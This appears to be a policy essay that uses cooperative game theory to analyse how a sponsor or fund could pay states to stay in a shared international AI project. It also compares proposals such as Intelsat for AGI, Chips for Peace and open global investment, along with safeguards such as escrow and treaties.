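The fund has spent 15 billion and the core is as empty as before. A larger unconditional payment wouldn't help. Let p(S) be the total that the members of coalition S receive from the fund whatever they do. This amount goes into what they would have by leaving and also into what they have by staying, so it cancels out of the excess:

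$$\bigl[v(S) + p(S)\bigr] - \bigl[x(S) + p(S)\bigr] = v(S) - x(S).$$

Giving each principal an unconditional 500 would not change A and B's incentive to leave, so a subsidy of 15 would still be necessary. This is true however the fund divides the money.

However, a poor country given a large unconditional payment might become less willing to sell its say in the project, and so could be harder to keep in it. The payment might also calm a government that fears being left with nothing. Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share AI's benefits could reduce the pressure to race, because a country that fell behind would lose less. Such a promise could make C less likely to start a risky programme of its own, but it wouldn't stop A and B from leaving to make 90.

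### Can a fund be fair and still hold the project together?

A fund justified by need should not stop paying people because their government has left an AI project. They need the money as much as before, and many may have opposed the decision. But a payment that continues after the government leaves gives the government no reason to stay.

The European Union has faced a milder form of this conflict. Under the rule it used to suspend funds to Hungary, a government that loses EU money must still pay the farmers, students and others it owes under EU programmes. A court can enforce this duty only while the country is a member. The rule also didn't protect students at about 20 Hungarian universities, who lost access to EU exchange grants because of a separate restriction on the foundations that run them.

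A fund could avoid some of this by paying both an unconditional floor, set according to need and paid to people in member and non-member countries, and a premium that the principals receive only while they stay. With 25 billion a year, for example, the fund could spend 10 billion on the floor and 15 billion on the premium. The floor would not affect stability, and the premium would have the same effect as any other conditional subsidy of 15 billion.

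Paying the floor to every country also means that none loses it by joining. Payments that go only to outsiders can discourage countries from joining, as Hoel and Schneider found for environmental treaties.

The floor should go directly to households, clinics or schools where possible. If it went through the government, officials could use it to replace money lost when the premium stopped, and the poor would bear the loss from the decision to leave. Direct payment doesn't fully prevent this, because a government could still cut its own spending on the same people, so it would be better not to let governments use the premium for basic services.

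The fund could also make the premium depend on what a principal does rather than on whether the project survives. Suppose it pays each principal 5 as long as that principal doesn't join a rival project. If A and B leave to build their own system, they lose 10 in total, which is enough to deter them at the least-core division of (50, 30, 20). C keeps its 5. The fund would then be paying C after the project has ended, but spending 5 billion may be reasonable to avoid punishing C for A and B's departure. This condition is also closer to the safety condition in the Oxford framework than a simple membership rule.

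The premium is harder to justify to donors who care about poverty. If the fund gave the 15 billion to the world's 700 million poorest people instead, each would get about 21 dollars a year. The premium goes to principals that can already build advanced AI, and its size depends on how well they could do by leaving. A charity that wanted to do the most good per dollar should pay it only if the project's survival helped people more than cash would, for example by preventing a dangerous race. Otherwise the money should come from a government or company that benefits from keeping the project together.

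Having different donors for the two payments would also protect the floor. If one fund had 25 billion a year for both, and A's preparations to leave raised the subsidy from 15 billion to 23 billion, the fund would have to cut the floor from 10 billion to 2 billion or let the project break up. If it cut the floor, A would gain 8 billion a year at the expense of the poorest people the fund supports. With separate donors, the subsidy's sponsor would have to find the extra 8 billion itself or refuse to pay.

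## Who would sponsor a shared AI project, and would the promise be believed?

A sponsor has to want the project to hold together and be able to spend 15 billion dollars a year on it for as long as some pair of principals could do better by leaving. The principals also have to believe the money will keep coming. The United States probably has the strongest motive and certainly has the means. But it would probably be a principal itself, which limits what its money can do. Its promises would also be harder to rely on if it got far ahead of its partners.

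### Who has the motive and the money?

| Possible sponsor | Why it might pay | Could it pay 15 billion a year? | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading state | To keep partners from building a rival system | Yes | It saves money if the partners' alternatives get worse |
| A group of outside states | To avoid a race, or to get access | Yes, together | Each would rather the others paid |
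| A development bank | To bring AI to poorer countries | Only by cutting other work | Some principals may be among its owners |
| A philanthropy | To lower the risk of a disaster | Hardly any could | It may own shares in an AI company |
| AI and chip companies | To win customers or avoid regulation | The largest could | They may compete with the project or sell to it |

A leading state can pay its partners to stay or make their alternatives less attractive. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they would want less computing power of their own for training advanced models. In the running example, cheap American applications that took customers away from a system built by B and C would lower the subsidy and their payments, just as blocking their chip imports would. But B and C could still be better off if the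 applications were worth more to them than the lost payments.

Outside states could share the cost. If ten of them each valued the project's survival at 3 billion a year, they could pay 1.5 billion each and all be better off. Each would still rather let the others pay, like the outsiders who could fund an environmental treaty. The ten could agree that no pledge counts unless everyone signs. But if one refused, the other nine would be tempted to drop that condition and cover the cost themselves, at about 1.67 billion each.

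Development banks mostly lend, and a loan the principals must repay adds nothing to what they can share. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries does give grants, but it has about 100 billion dollars for the three years to mid-2028, so the subsidy would take almost half of it. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder, so if it were a principal, part of the subsidy would be its own money.

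Even the Gates Foundation, one of the largest philanthropies, planned to spend only about $9 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has more wealth, but most of it is in shares of a company that might compete with the project.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sketches a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. He suggests that AI companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalization, and that chip makers might see the project as a new customer. The prospect of a new customer may explain AMD's contribution to the European Future AI Initiative. But a chip maker is an unreliable sponsor, because it could sell chips to both halves if the project split up.

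### When the sponsor is also a principal

Suppose A offers to pay the subsidy of 15 itself. The payments are still 55, 35 and 25, but A keeps only 40 of its 55. A and B then have 75 between them and could make 90 by leaving. A's payment only moves money among the three, who still have 100 to share. A would do better to leave with B than to pay, however rich it is.

The offer makes sense if A gets a benefit from the project that isn't counted in the 100. For example, A might save 15 a year on defence because no rival project exists. The project is then worth 115, and the core is no longer empty. A gets 40 in money and 15 in savings, and can't get a better deal elsewhere. But the savings must depend on all three staying. If A would save just as much in a partnership with B or C alone, the values of AB and AC also rise by 15, and the project is still 15 short of what a stable split requires.

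A could instead bind itself never to leave, like the committed countries in Carraro and Siniscalco's treaty model. Only B and C could then threaten to leave together. Any division that gave them a total of at least 60, such as (40, 35, 25), would be stable. A would get 10 less than in the least core, and nobody would have to pay a subsidy.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan for a shared project is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan leaves Taiwan out of this group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

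| Who holds equity | Share | What they do in return |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion and limits training elsewhere |
| The other eight founders | 15% in total | The same |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Don't train frontier models without permission or attack members |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Pay for their shares and accept the rules |

Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. Companies would get no votes. If they bought all 23 percent of the equity on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, just over two thirds of the votes,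 but it would still need five other founders to agree.

Countries that stay outside but keep to the training limit would also get restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of their 10 percent would be split equally among countries and half by population. If the project made 1 trillion dollars a year, each country would get about 260 million dollars plus about 6 dollars per inhabitant. China and India would each get about 9 billion dollars, although China could build a much stronger rival system than India could. The formula treats people more equally than payments based on outside options would, but it doesn't direct the money to the countries most tempted to compete.

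Equity in the project only divides what the project earns, so it adds no outside money. If the benefits in the running example followed the same rule and A received 52, B and C would have 48 between them and could make 60 by leaving. The plan relies partly on its training limit, and on denying chips and trade to those who break it, to make leaving less attractive.

### What happened to Intelsat's own shares

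The original Intelsat shows what can happen when partners' alternatives improve. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces its history from the interim agreement of 1964, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed it would keep at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent on top of the US share. For some of them, this fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

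The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms in return for a promise to renegotiate later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. The United States mainly wanted control of the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build. The final agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Those systems were competing with Intelsat by the 1980s, and Intelsat's members privatized it in 2001.

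The running example behaves similarly if B and C cannot build anything together at first. A then gets at least 70 in every stable division. As B and C catch up, the project needs no subsidy until their partnership is worth more than 30. By the time it is worth 60, A's stable payment has fallen to 55 and the subsidy has risen to 15. A sponsor might therefore pay nothing for years and then face a growing bill, so its promise has to cover the later years too.

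The AGI plan also begins with interim terms, which would end five years after the first AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. That could be a bad time for America's partners to renegotiate, because AGI might leave the United States much further ahead than it was at the start. Intelsat's members, by contrast, expected to be in a stronger position when their interim terms ended.

### Three other ways to share

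*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement under which states would each regulate their own AI developers, without a joint project. States would adopt common safety rules, share the benefits of AI, and use export controls to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The states that gain most from AI would pay, and the money would go mainly to poorer members as compensation for accepting the rules. Recipients could choose among subsidized access to models, help in adapting them, computing time, training and cash. O'Keefe leaves open how to fund this and how to verify compliance.

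*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and these might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Shareholders would receive profits in return for their capital, but nobody would be paid for membership. Charities or public funds could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest.

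Share ownership can still discourage rivals. Suppose a government owns 20 percent of a company that earns 100 billion a year. It could build a competing system that would earn 10 billion but cut the company's profits by 60 billion. The government would lose 12 billion in dividends, more than the new system would earn, so it would do better not to compete. An unconditional cash payment has no such effect, because the government would keep all of it even if it competed. Bostrom doesn't at present expect shares to be enough to make rivals such as China give up their own programmes.

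A second weakness is that the host country collects most of the tax. At the current federal rate of 21 percent, the United States would take 21 billion of a 100 billion profit before foreign shareholders received anything. It could offer them a tax concession, which would in effect be a side payment.

The third proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), is for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, since none could afford to keep up alone. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could receive licences and access in proportion. The paper projects that by 2028 a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with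 1,079,000 in the United States. These countries would still depend on American chip designs.

In the running example, this partnership corresponds to B and C working without A. Each billion it adds to their joint value raises the stable payment to each of them by half a billion, even if they end up in a project with A. Abecassis and colleagues also see joint models as useful in future negotiations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests another form of payment for such a group. Governments would commit to buying from each other's AI suppliers, and the orders would help the suppliers raise money.

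| Design | Who receives something | In what form | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Members and countries in good standing | Equity, model access, trade; for members also votes and chips | Investment and limits on rival training |
| Chips for Peace | Member states, especially poorer ones | Model access, computing time, training, cash | Accepting safety rules and export controls |
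| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Profits and votes | Capital |
| Joint development by mid-sized economies | Contributing members | Licences and access | Money, chips, data and staff |

### What exists in December 2026

None of these designs exists as proposed. Open global investment comes closest, because anyone with access to the stock market can buy shares in companies such as Alphabet. The European Future AI Initiative is a real multinational laboratory, but it is much smaller than the one Abecassis and colleagues propose.

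Other cooperation is smaller still or mainly scientific. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres and laboratories from several countries, including the United States, work on very large models. It also describes a project by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on training models together without moving data across borders. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* points to a non-profit service that gives people around the world access to Apertus and other open models.

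The United States also leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. Such arrangements can attract unlikely partners. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

The United States and China are discussing AI, but not a joint project to build it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation, and Trump has said he doesn't want to share the American lead. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI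 dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). An incident channel may make a later agreement easier, but it includes no payment to either side for giving up its own programme.

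### Paying with access, protection and votes

A sponsor can offer things other than money. Some offers share benefits: they make the recipient better off without much changing the balance of power. Others share power by giving the recipient capabilities or decisions that the sponsor can't easily override. The distinction isn't sharp, since enough money can also buy power.

| Payment | Could the sponsor take it back? | Would it help the recipient after leaving? |
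|---|---|---|
| Remote use of a model | Yes, at any time | Only through what the recipient has learned |
| A military guarantee | Yes, at a cost to its reputation | Not if it ends on departure |
| Votes or a veto in the project | Only by changing the rules | No |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Not easily | Yes |
| A copy of the model's parameters | No | Yes, a great deal |

The payments a recipient can trust most are often the ones that make it easier to leave the project. O'Keefe warns that a state could break the agreement and keep its chips or model parameters. Remote access avoids this but leaves the recipient dependent on the sponsor. Votes are a useful exception because they give the recipient power only inside the project.

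A vote can also be worth more to the member who receives it than it costs the member who grants it. Suppose C values a veto over military uses at 10 billion a year and the veto costs A 4 billion. Granting it adds 6 billion to the project's value and lowers the subsidy from 15 billion to 9 billion. If A and C could make the same trade in a project of their own, the value of AC would also rise by 6 billion, and the subsidy would fall only to 12 billion.

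A military guarantee is harder to use as an incentive. Many likely partners already have one from the United States, so it would have to threaten to withdraw the guarantee if they left the AI project. The partners might not believe the threat, and just making it could damage the alliance.

Partners can protect themselves by holding something the sponsor needs. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes compute-for-access deals, in which middle powers build data centres and offer them in return for access to advanced models. A host country could stop supplying computing power if it lost that access. This works only while the leading state needs foreign data centres.

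### When would a sponsor stop paying?

Belonging to the project can weaken the alternatives that made the subsidy necessary. Suppose B and C stop training their own models when they join, and after a few years a partnership between just the two of them would be worth only 30. The sponsor could then stop paying, and the only stable division of the 100 would be (70, 20, 10). B and C would each receive 15 less than before and could not do better by leaving.

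| | Sponsor pays | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC worth 60 | 15 | 55 | 35 | 25 |
| BC worth 30 | 0 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

B and C lose 30 between them. Half of this is the subsidy that the sponsor no longer pays, and the other half goes to A. If A is also the sponsor, its net income rises from 40 to 70. A principal that pays the subsidy therefore gains twice as much from ending it as an outside sponsor would. B and C could protect themselves by keeping their own laboratories running, but they would then be spending money to keep the option of leaving a project that the sponsor is paying them to stay in.

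Politics could end the payments sooner. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips, with almost no restrictions on the closest allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before it was due to take effect. A country that had planned its data centres around its place in that system would have had to plan them again. A legislature would also have to approve new money for a yearly subsidy every year.

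A sponsor's promise is hardest to believe when the sponsor may later stop needing its partners. If AI let the United States replace foreign engineers and design its own chip factories, its partners could not punish it for breaking a promise. They would foresee this, so they might refuse an agreement today that would benefit everyone if the United States could commit to keeping it.

### Which safeguards would help?

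| Safeguard | If a budget falls short | If a new government objects | If the sponsor gains a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | Covers the years deposited | Helps if a trustee abroad holds it | Helps only while money still buys what partners need |
| Phased steps | Limits the loss to one stage | The same | Fails if the main benefits come last |
| Verification | Reveals broken promises | The same | Could give early warning |
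| A treaty | Adds pressure to pay | Makes withdrawal slower and more costly | Nobody can enforce it |
| Irrevocable shares | Dividends don't need a yearly vote | Makes payments harder to stop | Only if the sponsor still respects property |

In escrow, a neutral trustee holds the money and releases it under agreed conditions. Here the trustee would pay the principals while all three stayed and return the money if one of them left. The deposit should reflect what members could lose. If B and C needed three years to rebuild their laboratories, they would lose 90 billion dollars in that time, so a deposit of three years of subsidy, 45 billion, would cover only half. Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's reserves in 2022, so a government that might come into conflict with them would not trust a bank in their countries to hold the deposit.

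Phased steps limit how much each side risks before the other has kept its word. Brundage's plan would start with secure chips and data centres, then combine safety research, and only later pool work on making AI more capable. Some useful products would appear along the way, but the widest distribution of benefits comes at the end, when the leader may need its partners least. Partners should therefore ask to receive more of their benefits early.

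Anyone can check whether a cash payment has arrived, but access to a model is harder to verify. The sponsor could secretly supply an older version or slow the service down. Partners would need inspectors on site to compare the service they receive with what the project uses internally. The inspectors could also watch for early signs that one member was about to pull far ahead, so that the others still had time to respond.

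A treaty can oblige a government to pay, but in the United States Congress would still have to approve the spending. A treaty would help most against a new government that disliked the project but cared about its reputation. A state with a decisive lead might not care about its reputation, and no court could force it to comply.

Shares don't depend on a yearly budget, but to work as a subsidy they would have to be shares in something other than the project, because shares in the project only redivide the 100. The sponsor should also hand them over gradually. If it gave the principals shares worth 15 billion at the end of each year in which all three stayed, they would have shares worth 45 billion after three years and would keep them whatever happened next. Those shares would give them no reason to stay, but would show that the sponsor keeps its promises, and the next 15 billion would still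 depend on their staying.

The safety of shares depends on the laws that protect them. To make it harder for the United States to seize an AGI company, Bostrom suggests placing data centres and intellectual property abroad, encouraging influential people to invest, and building in remote switches that let the data centres run only while they receive coded messages from enough countries. If eight countries could send messages and the centres needed three, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent. Forethought would also split the encrypted model parameters among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of two thirds.

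These technical controls give the partners a share of power instead of a promise of future benefits, so they could still protect the partners if the United States no longer needed their help. The controls have to be in place before the lead becomes decisive, and they cover only the machines and models that contain them. If the United States secretly trained a better system in other data centres, the partners could switch off the shared project but not the new system.
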